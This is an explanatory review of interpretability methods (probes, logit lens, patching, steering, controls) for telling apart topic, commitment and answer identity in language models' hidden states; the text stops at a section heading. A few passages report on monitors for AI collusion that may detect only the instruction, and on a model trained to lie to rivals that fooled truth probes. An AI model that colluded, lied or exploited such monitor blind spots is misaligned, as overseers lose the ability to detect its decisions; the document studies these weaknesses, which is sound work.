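# Topic, commitment and answer identity in the hidden states of language models

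## The question and the background it needs

A language model answers a question by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer produces an internal state, a long list of numbers, for the next layer to work on. *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) tested four openly available models on 2,256 factual questions, including "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" Ponce was an Argentine writer, so the correct answer is "Argentina". Halfway through the layers, before the model has written anything, its state could already hold any of three pieces of information: that the question is about a person's nationality, that one answer is clearly ahead of its rivals, and that the leading answer is Argentina.

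The three facts are *topic*, the subject of the question; *commitment*, whether one answer is far ahead of the others; and *answer identity*, which answer that is. Knowing one does not give the others. For example, an observer could not predict the reply from the topic alone, or from knowing only that some answer was far ahead. Researchers don't yet know whether models hold the three separately or whether they only look separate because of how researchers have measured them. This question is studied in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's output from the computation inside it.

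### From a question to a word

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Models differ in where they split text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one of Meta's open models, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and the model's layers then revise the vector at each token position. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a 32-layer model in which each vector has 4,096 entries.

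A layer does not overwrite the vector. It reads it, computes something and adds the result back in:

state after the layer = state before it + output of attention + output of the perceptron

The perceptron (in full, multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately, while attention connects the positions. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector the *residual stream* and describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only by writing to it and reading from it. At any point, it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added at that position. Information therefore stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. The fact that a question is about nationality could remain there long after the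 model has stopped using it.

A *hidden state* is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. A 20-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces 640 hidden states, so a claim about what the model represents is a claim about a few specific ones.

Information moves between positions only through attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and Elhage and colleagues describe a head as reading from the residual stream of one token and writing to that of another. A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the state at "Ponce" can reflect "What country is Aníbal" but not "a citizen of". Most studies measure the state at the last position because only that position has access to the whole question and the model produces its reply from there.

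The *readout position* is the position at which a researcher records the hidden state, and it needs to be stated every time. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) use both the final token of the prompt, before any answer exists, and the final token of an answer they have appended to the question. At the second position the model has just read the answer, so finding it in the hidden state there is much less surprising than finding it at the end of the question alone.

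After the last layer, the output layer multiplies the final state by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to produce one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, this converts 1,600 numbers into 50,257 scores. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again, so a three-token name takes three runs.

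Rana's four models have between 16 and 42 layers, so layer 15 is close to the end of one and just over a third of the way through another. *Depth* makes positions easier to compare by expressing them as a fraction, from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. However, two models at depth 0.5 may not be equally far along in answering the question.

### Reading a state and changing it

A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that predicts some property from hidden states. To build one for the Ponce example, a researcher would run a few thousand questions through a model, save the state of each at a chosen layer and position, and label each state with the property of interest. They would then fit the probe to some of the labeled states and test it on the rest. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the state by a weight and add up the results. The labels determine what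 the probe predicts, so the same saved states can be used to predict the subject of the question, the answer the model gave, or how far ahead that answer was.

A property is *decodable* when a probe for it does well on new questions and better than suitable controls. That does not show that the model uses the property. For example, in *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) show a model a picture, ask whether it contains an object such as a blue sphere, and then probe the hidden states for properties the question didn't mention, such as whether the sphere is metal or rubber. Even if a probe recovered the material perfectly, the material might play no part in the model's "yes".

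The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the *logit lens* in a blog post, *interpreting GPT* (2020). It passes a state from the middle of the network directly through the model's own output layer, skipping the remaining layers, to produce a ranked list of tokens. It needs no training. The method would not work on every possible network. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same replies, but the lens would then produce gibberish. Nostalgebraist suggests that the lens works because each layer only adds to what is already there, which makes it easy for the network to keep the same coordinates throughout.

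The lens can mislead where coordinates shift between layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), from Anthropic, introduces a lens meant to correct this. Lincroft and colleagues add that a token ranked first at layer 10 may lose its place later, and that information the model depends on may never appear as a top-ranked token. The second caution matters most for topic and commitment. The lens reads out words, so it can show "Argentina", but the fact that a question has a clear favourite doesn't correspond to any word the model is about to write.

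An *intervention*, unlike a probe or a lens, alters a hidden state partway through the model's run to see whether the output changes. One of the two common kinds, *patching*, replaces a state with one from a different run. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the first and saves its states, then runs the second, which the model completes with "Rome". The researcher then runs the second prompt again, but replaces the state at one layer and one position with the saved state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output changes to "Paris", that state was enough to produce the answer in the new setting. If the output stays the same, the information that distinguishes the two prompts was elsewhere.

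*Steering* keeps the model's state and adds a vector to it. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, build their vectors from averages. Their prompts pose sums such as "Two months from March is". To steer the model from May to June, they average the last-token states of all prompts that the model answers with June, subtract the average for all prompts that it answers with May, and add the difference to the state of a prompt in the May group. The effect they report is

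(logit of June − logit of May) after steering, minus (logit of June − logit of May) before it

so that zero means the push did nothing and a positive number means that June gained on May.

Patching replaces everything in a state, including the subject, the favoured answer, the size of that answer's lead and anything else the state encodes. A steering vector is more selective, but how selective depends on the groups of prompts used to compute it. If the prompts that lead to June also differ from those that lead to May in wording or difficulty, the vector includes those differences too.

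### Three things one state might hold

*Topic* is what a question is about, whatever answer the model gives. It can be defined broadly or narrowly, so the topic of the Ponce question could be geography, nationality, or Ponce. Topic and answer can vary independently, as Rana's questions show. Some ask for a person's citizenship, some for the country a town is in, and some for the country a film is from. A question about Ponce and one about a town in Argentina differ in topic but share an answer. If the second question instead asks for a Chilean painter's citizenship, both questions are about nationality, but their answers differ.

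*Answer identity* is the particular answer a model favours or gives, whether right or wrong. If a model says that Ponce was Chilean, the answer identity is Chile. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn against confusing the true answer, the answer the model ends up giving, and the answer it favours at some earlier moment. All three are the same on easy questions, so a probe trained on those questions could be tracking any of them. Answer identity is also broader than the next token, since "Argentina" and "He was a citizen of Argentina" start differently but give the same answer. Yu and colleagues therefore pool all continuations that give the same answer before calculating that answer's probability.

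*Commitment* is how settled the model's choice is, whichever answer it favours. This is the most ambiguous of the terms, because researchers use it, or similar terms, in at least three senses, and a model can be committed in one sense but not another.

The most familiar sense of commitment is strength of preference, or how far ahead the favoured answer is at a given moment. Suppose a model gives Argentina a probability of 80% and Chile 10%. The *log-odds margin* is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two, here about 2.1. If the probabilities were swapped, it would be −2.1. The sign shows which answer leads and the size shows by how much, so a probe that predicts the signed margin captures both answer identity and commitment. Measuring strength without identifying the answer requires a different quantity, such as the chance that two independent samples from the model agree, which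 Yu and colleagues use.

Commitment can also mean stability over time. Zhang and colleagues study models that write some reasoning before a yes-or-no verdict. They define the commitment point as the earliest token, before the verdict becomes visible, at which the model favours its eventual answer by a log-odds margin of at least 2 (about 88% of the probability the two answers share) and after which that answer never loses the lead. This point can only be identified once the text is finished, because it depends on what comes later. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar rule but requires the lasting answer to be correct. A model that settles on a wrong answer and never changes it therefore counts as uncommitted, so the rule doesn't measure commitment as defined here. Stability can also be measured across layers, by finding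 the layer at which the eventual answer takes the lead for good.

The remaining sense is resistance to intervention, or how hard it is to change the answer by altering the hidden states. Haim and McNamee intervene layer by layer at both the tokens that state the problem (the starting month, for example) and the last token, where the model produces its answer. If altering the state at the starting month no longer changes the output from some layer onward, the answer has stopped depending on the state at that token, though it may still be easy to change at the last one. Resistance therefore depends on the particular intervention and where it is applied, and an intervention can fail simply because the researcher chose the wrong place.

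Strength and stability don't always go together. A model might give one answer 95% of the probability and drop it a sentence later, or it might favor one answer narrowly from start to finish. Anyone using the word "commitment" therefore has to specify which sense they mean. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) uses "self-commitment" for cases where an answer the model has already written changes its reply to a different question about the same entity. This use falls outside all three senses, because the model has already made its choice and the result is part of the text.

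### When a monitor reads the wrong thing

The distinctions matter in practice because developers would like to monitor models' hidden states with probes that raise an alarm when a model decides to do something it should not. Such a probe learns whatever separates the bad examples from the good ones in its training data. If every bad example also concerns a suspicious subject, a probe that detects the subject will score as well as one that detects the decision. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an everyday case of this problem, in which probes meant to catch malicious requests also flag harmless ones with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

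The stakes are higher with AI agents that work in groups. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) object to the way monitors for secret collusion were tested. Every colluding agent in those tests had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a monitor could do well by detecting the instruction alone. To show whether a monitor detects the decision to collude, a test also needs agents that receive the instruction and refuse it. These agents share a topic with the colluders but have made the opposite decision. A monitor that had learned only the topic would raise the alarm on both, and the operator couldn't tell from the alarm which kind of agent had set it off.

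## What it would mean for the three to be encoded separately, and how to test it

The claim that a model encodes topic, commitment and answer identity separately can mean four things, some much stronger than others.

The weakest sense of separate encoding is *decodability*, which requires a probe for each property to beat suitable controls on new questions. All three probes could do this while relying on the same information. If a model's commitment were high for every answer about nationality and low for every answer about films, one number in the hidden state would be enough for both the topic probe and the commitment probe to succeed.

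*Conditional decodability* requires that a probe can read each property while the other two are held fixed. Among nationality questions that a model answers confidently, a probe should separate those it will answer with "Argentina" from those it will answer with "Chile". Among nationality questions it will answer with "Argentina", another probe should separate the uncertain answers from the confident ones. Testing this mostly requires better data, because the questions have to cover every combination of topic, answer and commitment, including the rare ones.

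*Separate directions* is a claim about geometry: the weights of a linear probe form a vector, which defines a direction in the space of hidden states. If answer identity has its own directions, a researcher can delete them from every state and train new probes on what remains, and those probes will recover topic and commitment but not the answer. Conditional decodability doesn't guarantee separate directions. Suppose a model used a single number for both topic and answer: −3 for a town in Chile, −1 for a town in Argentina, 1 for a Chilean painter and 3 for an Argentine one. Topic and answer would each be readable with the other fixed, but deleting that number would remove both.

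*Separate control* concerns how the model uses the state. An intervention on one property should change that property and leave the other two alone. For example, an intervention on answer identity might switch the reply from Argentina to Chile, with an equally large lead, while the model still treats the question as one about nationality. The researcher therefore has to measure all three properties after the intervention. Separate directions don't guarantee separate control, because later layers may ignore a direction or combine several of them.

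### A small example with numbers

Suppose that a hidden state consists of only three numbers:

state = (topic, commitment, answer)

The dataset has 100 questions about a painter's citizenship, of which the model answers 80 with Argentina and 20 with Chile, and 100 about which country a town is in, of which it answers 20 with Argentina and 80 with Chile. Topic is 1 for the painter questions and −1 for the town questions. Answer is 1 for Argentina and −1 for Chile. Commitment runs from 0 to 1.

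Now take an early layer that encodes the topic but not yet an answer, so the third number is 0 in every state. A probe trained to predict the answer can use only the topic. It will predict Argentina for every painter and Chile for every town, and it will be right 160 times out of 200, or 80% of the time. The layer contains no answer, but a researcher could easily report from this accuracy that the answer is already largely readable there.

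Crossing topics with answers exposes the mistake. The researcher picks new questions so that the model answers half of those about painters with Argentina and half with Chile, and does the same for towns. The topic-reading probe now scores 50%, no better than a coin flip. On the 40 exceptions in the original dataset it scores zero. At a later layer that does contain the answer, a probe can score 100% on all of these. Other common checks differ in whether they catch the problem:

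| Test | Layer with topic only | Layer with topic and answer |
|---|---|---|
| New questions, same proportions | 80% | 100% |
| Probe trained on labels shuffled across all questions | about 50% | about 50% |
| Probe trained on labels shuffled within each topic | about 80% | about 80% |
| Classifier that sees only the topic words in the question | 80% | 80% |
| Topics crossed with answers | 50% | 100% |

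Shuffling across all questions makes the topic-only layer look good, since 80% is far above 50%. Shuffling within each topic keeps the 80–20 split, which shows that topic alone would achieve 80%.

The imbalance also affects steering. Suppose commitment is the same for every question at the later layer. The average state for Argentina (its *answer centroid*) has a topic value of 0.6, because 80 of its 100 questions are about painters. Chile's centroid has a topic value of −0.6. Subtracting Chile's centroid from Argentina's gives the vector (1.2, 0, 2), which has a topic component. Adding it to a question about a Chilean town moves the answer from −1 to 1, as intended, but also moves the topic from −1 to 0.2, which is on the painters' side. An experimenter who checked only the reply would miss this. If commitment were also higher for painters than for towns, averaging 0.9 and 0.5, the vector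 would raise commitment by 0.24 as well.

### Controls and where they came from

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing back to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) to predict grammar and meaning. Researchers often took a high score as a sign that a model had learned the property. But when some of them ran the same probes on models with random weights, the probes could still predict a significant amount.

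A probe can also score well by memorizing. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label, such as an arbitrary part of speech, that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict such labels only by memorizing each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this *control task*. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's lower selectivity is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

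Hewitt and Liang also compared two layers of ELMo, an early language model. Accuracy was slightly higher at the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher at the second (31.4 against 26.0). The layer that appears to represent grammar better therefore depends on the measure. The same could be true of claims about the layer at which an answer appears.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for rewarding pure memorization and not resembling language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in a control task. Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to extend them from words to whole sentences. Topic, commitment and answer identity are properties of whole questions, so researchers who study them need other controls.

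The simplest check is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) explains that a probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples will fit its training data perfectly whether or not there is anything to find. The study therefore tests the probe on data it has not seen, and repeats the procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels to see what score meaningless labels produce. *Not One Belief* (2026) tracks whether a probe for correctness gives higher scores as a conversation goes on, even on questions that the model keeps getting wrong. On one model the scores rose by 0.383, while probes trained on shuffled labels gave a rise near zero. On three others, between 29% and 59% of the shuffled probes produced as large a rise as the real one, so the result there could easily be chance.

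Shuffling labels within groups controls for shortcuts like the one in the worked example. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other relationship between states and labels.

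*Text-only baselines* test whether a probe finds anything in the hidden state that couldn't be predicted from the question alone. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to small models and trained probes to predict, before the first word of the reply, whether it would be correct. The baselines were four classifiers that used features such as the question's words, length, subject area and expected difficulty. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe beat the best baseline by 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise, and on obscure questions it did 2.5 points worse than the baseline. A probe that separated upcoming refusals from confident wrong answers had a larger lead, of 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. The hidden states of these two models therefore add information about whether the model will refuse, but on Qwen3-1.7B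 they add little about whether it will be right. Kazei notes that the comparison slightly favours the probes, because each probe's score is the best from 29 layers and the baseline's is the best from four classifiers.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a starker result for models that write out conclusions from premises. Before the model answered, a classifier given four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, beat every hidden-state probe when both had to transfer to new conditions. For states recorded partway through written reasoning, a comparable baseline would also have to include the words the model has written so far.

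A dataset without the shortcut is even better. Kazei notes that many benchmarks mix easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training data ends. Correct answers then coincide almost entirely with older facts, so a probe can succeed by detecting a recent year. To avoid this, Kazei added obscure older facts, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, which the model probably saw in training but often gets wrong.

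How the researcher splits the data also matters. If questions about liver disease appear in both the training and test sets, a probe can score well by learning which label such questions usually get. *CG-Probes* (2026), which grades patients' questions, pairs each question with a higher-grade one on the same topic and keeps each cluster of topics within a single split. *Transfer* is stricter still, because it tests the probe on a different dataset without retraining. In this test, Kazei's correctness probe kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the most common label on Llama 3.2 3B, but the advantage collapsed on the other two models.

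If the two labels agree on every example instead of 80% of them, more data of the same kind cannot help separate them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this *perfect aliasing*. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit (0 or 1), which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies could be reading either the true bit or the answer the game calls for, because the two always match in those conversations. Jayabahu tested such probes on a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to lie to rivals every time. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

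In conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC for the truth was 0.006, so its ranking was almost perfectly reversed. The truth was still readable from the same states, since a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on them. The first probe's low score therefore doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. The prompt also states the bit outright, so the second probe may be decoding a retained copy of it.

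### Deleting a direction

To erase a direction, a researcher removes the part of each state that lies along it:

new state = state − (state · u) u

The vector u has length one and points in the direction to erase, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) uses a more general version that can remove up to 64 directions at once.

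Any imbalance in the data affects erasure. In the worked example, the true answer direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing it sets the answer to zero while leaving topic intact. If the researcher instead removed the difference between the averages, (1.2, 0, 2), scaled to length one, the topic value would change too. In (topic, answer) coordinates, a question about an Argentine painter would move from (1, 1) to about (0.29, −0.18), and one about a Chilean painter from (1, −1) to about (1.18, −0.71). The erasure would also fail to remove the answer, since the two questions would still be easy to tell apart. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) gives a mathematical treatment of this kind of problem, in which one label helps to predict another.

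Even with good data, there may be no single direction to erase. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) used two methods to find a direction in Qwen3-0.6B that separates 200 maths problems from 200 factual questions: subtracting one group's average state from the other's, and training a probe. Both directions separated the prompts almost perfectly in the middle layers, but near layer 15 the cosine between them was only about 0.73, an angle of about 43 degrees. Near-perfect classification therefore didn't identify a unique direction or establish what the direction represented. A classifier given only the words of the prompts was already 96% accurate, compared with 99.75% for the hidden states.

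Nabi then examined a version of the model with further training on maths. The directions had changed, with an average cosine of about 0.45 between the old and new ones at corresponding layers. The information was still present, since new probes separated the groups almost perfectly.

Jayabahu shows that retraining a probe whenever conditions change can also mislead. On one variant of the prompt in the ally-and-rival game, a probe retrained on that variant's ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.080 on rivals, while a probe carried over unchanged from another prompt had 0.986. Both were 100% accurate on allies, so the ally data could not have shown which to trust.

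Different directions can also have the same effect on behaviour. Kazei found three candidate directions for refusal in Qwen3-1.7B, using a probe, a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks states into separate features) and direct optimization. They were 50 to 81 degrees apart, but pushing states along any of them turned most confident wrong answers into the opening words of a refusal. A convincing test of separate directions therefore has to delete one direction, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until the new probe fails, then check whether topic and commitment are still readable. Deleting the same number of random directions shows how much damage erasure does by itself. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) makes a related comparison of its probe directions with random directions and random labels.

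### Decodable and used

None of this shows that a model uses what a probe can read. According to Belinkov, this is because researchers train the probe after the model, and the probe's score doesn't depend on what the model goes on to do. In experiments Belinkov describes, researchers trained models on data where some property was always the same and so could not help with the task, but probes could still predict that property from the models' states.

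Erasure can test whether a model uses information if the researcher checks the model's replies instead of another probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed the direction of a truth probe at layer 20, which flipped the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing 16 features, chosen because they matched the probe and affected the output, flipped 12.1%, while removing random features flipped 0.7%. The model was therefore using some of what the probe read, although most replies did not depend on it.

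*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) distinguishes three properties of demographic identity in models that answer surveys as a particular kind of person, such as a Democrat aged 18 to 29. Identity is *readable* if a probe can recover a group's opinions from the model's states. It is *faithful* if groups that differ more in real surveys are also further apart inside the model. It is *used* if changing it changes the model's answers. Earlier work had shown that identity was readable. Robbani compared distances between groups in Mistral-7B with distances in Pew Research Center survey data, and found correlations of up to about 0.63 after correcting for the search over a thousand locations.

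The model barely used this information. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved its predictions by less than 2% of their total error. In one example, a real 11-point gap between age groups shrank to 1.7 points in the model's predictions. Robbani then patched all 32 attention heads at each layer for six combinations of attributes. Race and political ideology showed the clearest effect, although their internal map was one of the least accurate (a correlation of about 0.30). Education and income had a more accurate map (about 0.58) but showed no reliable effect at any layer. The accuracy of the map didn't predict whether the model used the information. Robbani tested only one model and patched one layer at a time, so the model could have relied on copies of the information in other layers.

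A property may also be readable at one depth and matter at another. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examines conversations about planning research, in which a model has to infer how expert its partner is. Probes read the partner's expertise best in the early layers but were close to chance by the middle of the network. The study then injected the difference between expert and novice states at various layers and measured how much of it reached a fixed point near the end. The injection had almost no effect in the layers where expertise was most readable, but nearly all of it reached that point when injected past the midpoint, an effect more than ten times as large.

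The late injection puts back a difference in expertise that probes could hardly find in the late layers. It shows that those layers would respond to such a difference, but not that one is normally present, so it doesn't establish that the model stores expertise early and acts on it late. The study also covers only one model and artificial conversations. Even so, the results are a reason not to choose where to intervene by picking the layer with the best probe score.

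### Changing one property and not the other

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) comes closer to testing separate control. In one of its stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and the owner then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. The model has to say where Alice would go to find it. The answer is Elm Avenue if she missed the move and Juniper Lane if she saw it. Stories like this can vary both in whether Alice's belief is out of date and in which street is the answer.

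The researchers built pairs of prompts that differed in the belief's status but not the answer, and other pairs that differed in the answer but not the belief's status. They then patched each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from one prompt to the other. The heads that mattered most were in layers 29 to 35 for belief status and layers 36 to 46 for the answer. Across all heads, the effects on belief status and the effects on the answer had a correlation of only 0.21. When both properties changed together, the sum of the separate effects predicted the result almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98. Belief status and answer therefore depended on largely different parts of the network.

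It was less clear what the earlier heads represented. In these stories, an outdated belief always points to the first location mentioned, so the heads might have been tracking the answer's position in the text rather than the belief. Sahin and colleagues wanted to compare the similarities between the heads' outputs with those each explanation predicts. But within each type of story, the two sets of predictions correlated at 0.996 to 0.999, so this comparison could not distinguish between the explanations.

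They avoided the problem by using Python programs. After "b = a.copy()", the list b keeps its old values when a changes, much like an outdated belief. After "b = a", b changes with a. Programs can vary whether b is a copy independently of where the answer appears, and the correlation between the two predictions fell below 0.1. In the first set of programs, the outputs of heads chosen for their effect in code matched copy status at 0.85 and no position measure above 0.21. In a second set, position was the better match (0.41 against 0.29). The researchers therefore patched heads between programs in which the answer was at the same position. The effects were still 89% to 99% as large as without that restriction, so they didn't depend on a difference in position.

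Steering was less selective. Sahin and colleagues took the average difference between outdated-belief and accurate-belief states after layer 41 and added four times that difference to the hidden states for stories in which Alice's belief was accurate. The model's answer switched to the other location in 31% of these stories. But the same change also lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 0.90 to 0.63 on simple questions about where something was, which involved no beliefs.

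## Topic: what the middle layers hold about the subject of a question

"What a question is about" covers several things that a probe would need different labels for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The prompt's *subject area* is zoology, and the *type of answer* it calls for is a number. It describes the animal without naming it, whereas the Ponce question contains a *named entity*, Ponce. To reach the answer, 8, the model has to work out that the animal is a spider, which is an *intermediate step*.

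Subject area and named entity both count as topic, because the wording of the question determines them before the model has worked anything out. The wording also determines the type of answer, but this is harder to classify as topic because it narrows down the answer itself. Knowing only that a question calls for a country rules out every city, language and sport. Rana allowed for this by comparing each state only with answers of the same kind. The intermediate step fits the definition of topic least well, since "spider" appears nowhere in the question and the model has to compute it.

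### Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning

Most evidence about topic concerns subject areas. In an influential example, *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) compared two ways of preparing a model for multiple-choice questions. *Few-shot prompting* puts a few solved examples in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on such examples, after which the prompt contains none. The two can work about equally well. Llama-3-8B got 65.1% of questions right with five examples in the prompt and 64.8% after fine-tuning.

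Doimo and colleagues gave six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families 9,181 questions from MMLU, a standard test with 57 subjects and four lettered options per question. They used up to 200 questions per subject. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt at every layer, then looked for clusters without using the subject or answer labels.

The algorithm estimates how crowded the space is around each state, using the distance to its 16th-nearest neighbour. A state in a more crowded spot than its neighbours becomes the peak of a cluster, and every other state joins the cluster of its nearest neighbour in a denser spot. If the dip in density between two peaks is small enough to be chance, the algorithm merges them. The number of clusters therefore comes from the data. To compare the clusters with the 57 subjects, the researchers used the adjusted Rand index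 (ARI), which looks at every pair of questions and checks whether the clusters and the subjects agree on keeping the pair together or apart:

ARI = (pairs in agreement − agreements expected by chance) / (all pairs − agreements expected by chance)

It is 0 for random clusters and 1 for a perfect match. They also calculated it for the answer letters A to D.

| Model | Subjects, no examples | Subjects, five examples | Letters, five examples | Letters, fine-tuned |
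|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | about 0.25 | 0.82 | below 0.05 | about 0.25 |
| Llama-3-70B | about 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.35–0.40 | about 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | below 0.18 | 0.63 | below 0.05 | about 0.2 |

With five examples in the prompt, the early layers grouped questions by subject. At the best layer of Llama-3-8B, more than 80% of the questions in 75 of the 77 clusters came from a single subject, and related subjects were close together, with medicine next to biology and physics next to chemistry. Fine-tuning had its main effect in later layers. Between layers 20 and 30 of the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a few large clusters contained more than 70% of the questions, and over 90% of the questions in them shared an answer letter.

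The arrangement changed near the middle of the network. In Llama-3-8B with examples in the prompt, the number of clusters fell from 60–70 to 10–20 after layer 16 of 32. The states' intrinsic dimension (roughly, how many independent directions they vary in locally) peaked at about the same layer. Results were similar in the same model on a second set of about 6,700 questions, mostly from science subjects.

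The subject clusters were clearest well before the middle, though, at around layer 4 of 32 in Llama-3-8B and layer 7 of 80 in Llama-3-70B. The two methods also differed less in the larger model, which grouped questions by letter almost as well with examples in its prompt as it did after fine-tuning. Doimo and colleagues suggest that the two methods produce more similar states as models become more accurate.

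The high subject scores may be largely due to the prompts. The examples came from a pool with only five questions per subject. If each question's examples came from its own subject, as is usual with MMLU, then all the five-example prompts for astronomy contained the same five astronomy questions. Their states could cluster because the prompts shared most of their text, even if the model hadn't recognised the subject. Giving each question examples from a random subject would test this. The scores without examples don't have this problem, but they are much lower and more sensitive to the algorithm's settings. When the algorithm was made much stricter about which peaks to keep, the score for Llama-3-8B without examples fell to 0.02, while the score with five examples stayed at about 0.8.

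A low clustering score doesn't mean that the information is missing. Llama-3-8B with five examples scored below 0.05 for letters in its late layers, but the last state must contain the letter because the model computes its letter directly from that state. Clustering finds only the groups that dominate the distances between states. For example, points that fill a disc evenly form no clusters, but a straight line can still split them perfectly into two classes.

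Later work finds that the answer plays a larger role in models not fine-tuned for the task. In the chat models Rana tested, with no examples in the prompt, hidden states group by answer starting at a layer 47% to 71% of the way through the model. The average state for a country also identified that country across questions about people, towns and films, so the states weren't grouped by subject. Rana's method had an advantage over the clustering algorithm because it used the answers to build the averages, while the algorithm had to find groups without them.

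The layers before the onset also hold some information about the model's eventual answer, not just the topic. The nearest average matched that answer for 20% to 55% of questions, compared with 11% to 18% for a method that used only the question's spelling. Rana suggests that this early signal may come from what the model associates with a name before it retrieves the fact.

### Why the middle layers often work best

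Work on embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts in tasks such as search, also supports the idea that middle layers hold the meaning of a text. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested embeddings from every layer of several kinds of language model on 32 tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model.

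To explain this, they measured how each layer arranges its states. One measure, *prompt entropy*, describes how widely the vectors for a prompt's tokens spread out:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one of their main directions. If four directions have equal shares, the entropy is about 1.39. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.17, which means the layer has compressed the prompt into little more than one direction. Another measure, *curvature*, is the average angle by which the path through the tokens' vectors turns from one token to the next. Three more (InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME) test whether a text keeps a similar and recognisable state after someone splits its words or adds typing errors.

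In Pythia, a family of models trained to predict the next token, entropy dips sharply in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues argue that these layers have discarded low-level noise but kept the meaning, while the last layer may have become too specialised in predicting the next token. An image model trained to predict the next patch of a picture showed the same dip, and its middle layers also performed best. In image models trained in other ways, performance improved all the way to the last layer.

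Compression is a plausible explanation, but it can't be the whole one. All of the measures tracked task performance closely across the layers of Pythia-410M, but many quantities rise or fall towards the middle of a network, and they will all correlate with one another. BERT, which reads text in both directions, has no comparable dip in entropy, yet its intermediate layers also outperform its last layer.

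The result is also limited as evidence about topic, because only six of the 32 tasks involve sorting texts into groups such as research fields or discussion forums. Others ask about emotion, a user's intention, or whether two sentences mean the same thing, so the average doesn't show which layer is best for topic. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its written reasoning, and the best layers again lay between the middle and the end. The analysis focuses on layer 48 of 64 in one model and layer 21 of 28 in another. A property that is easiest to read before the last layer could therefore be a topic, an answer or something else.

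### The spider, which is neither topic nor answer

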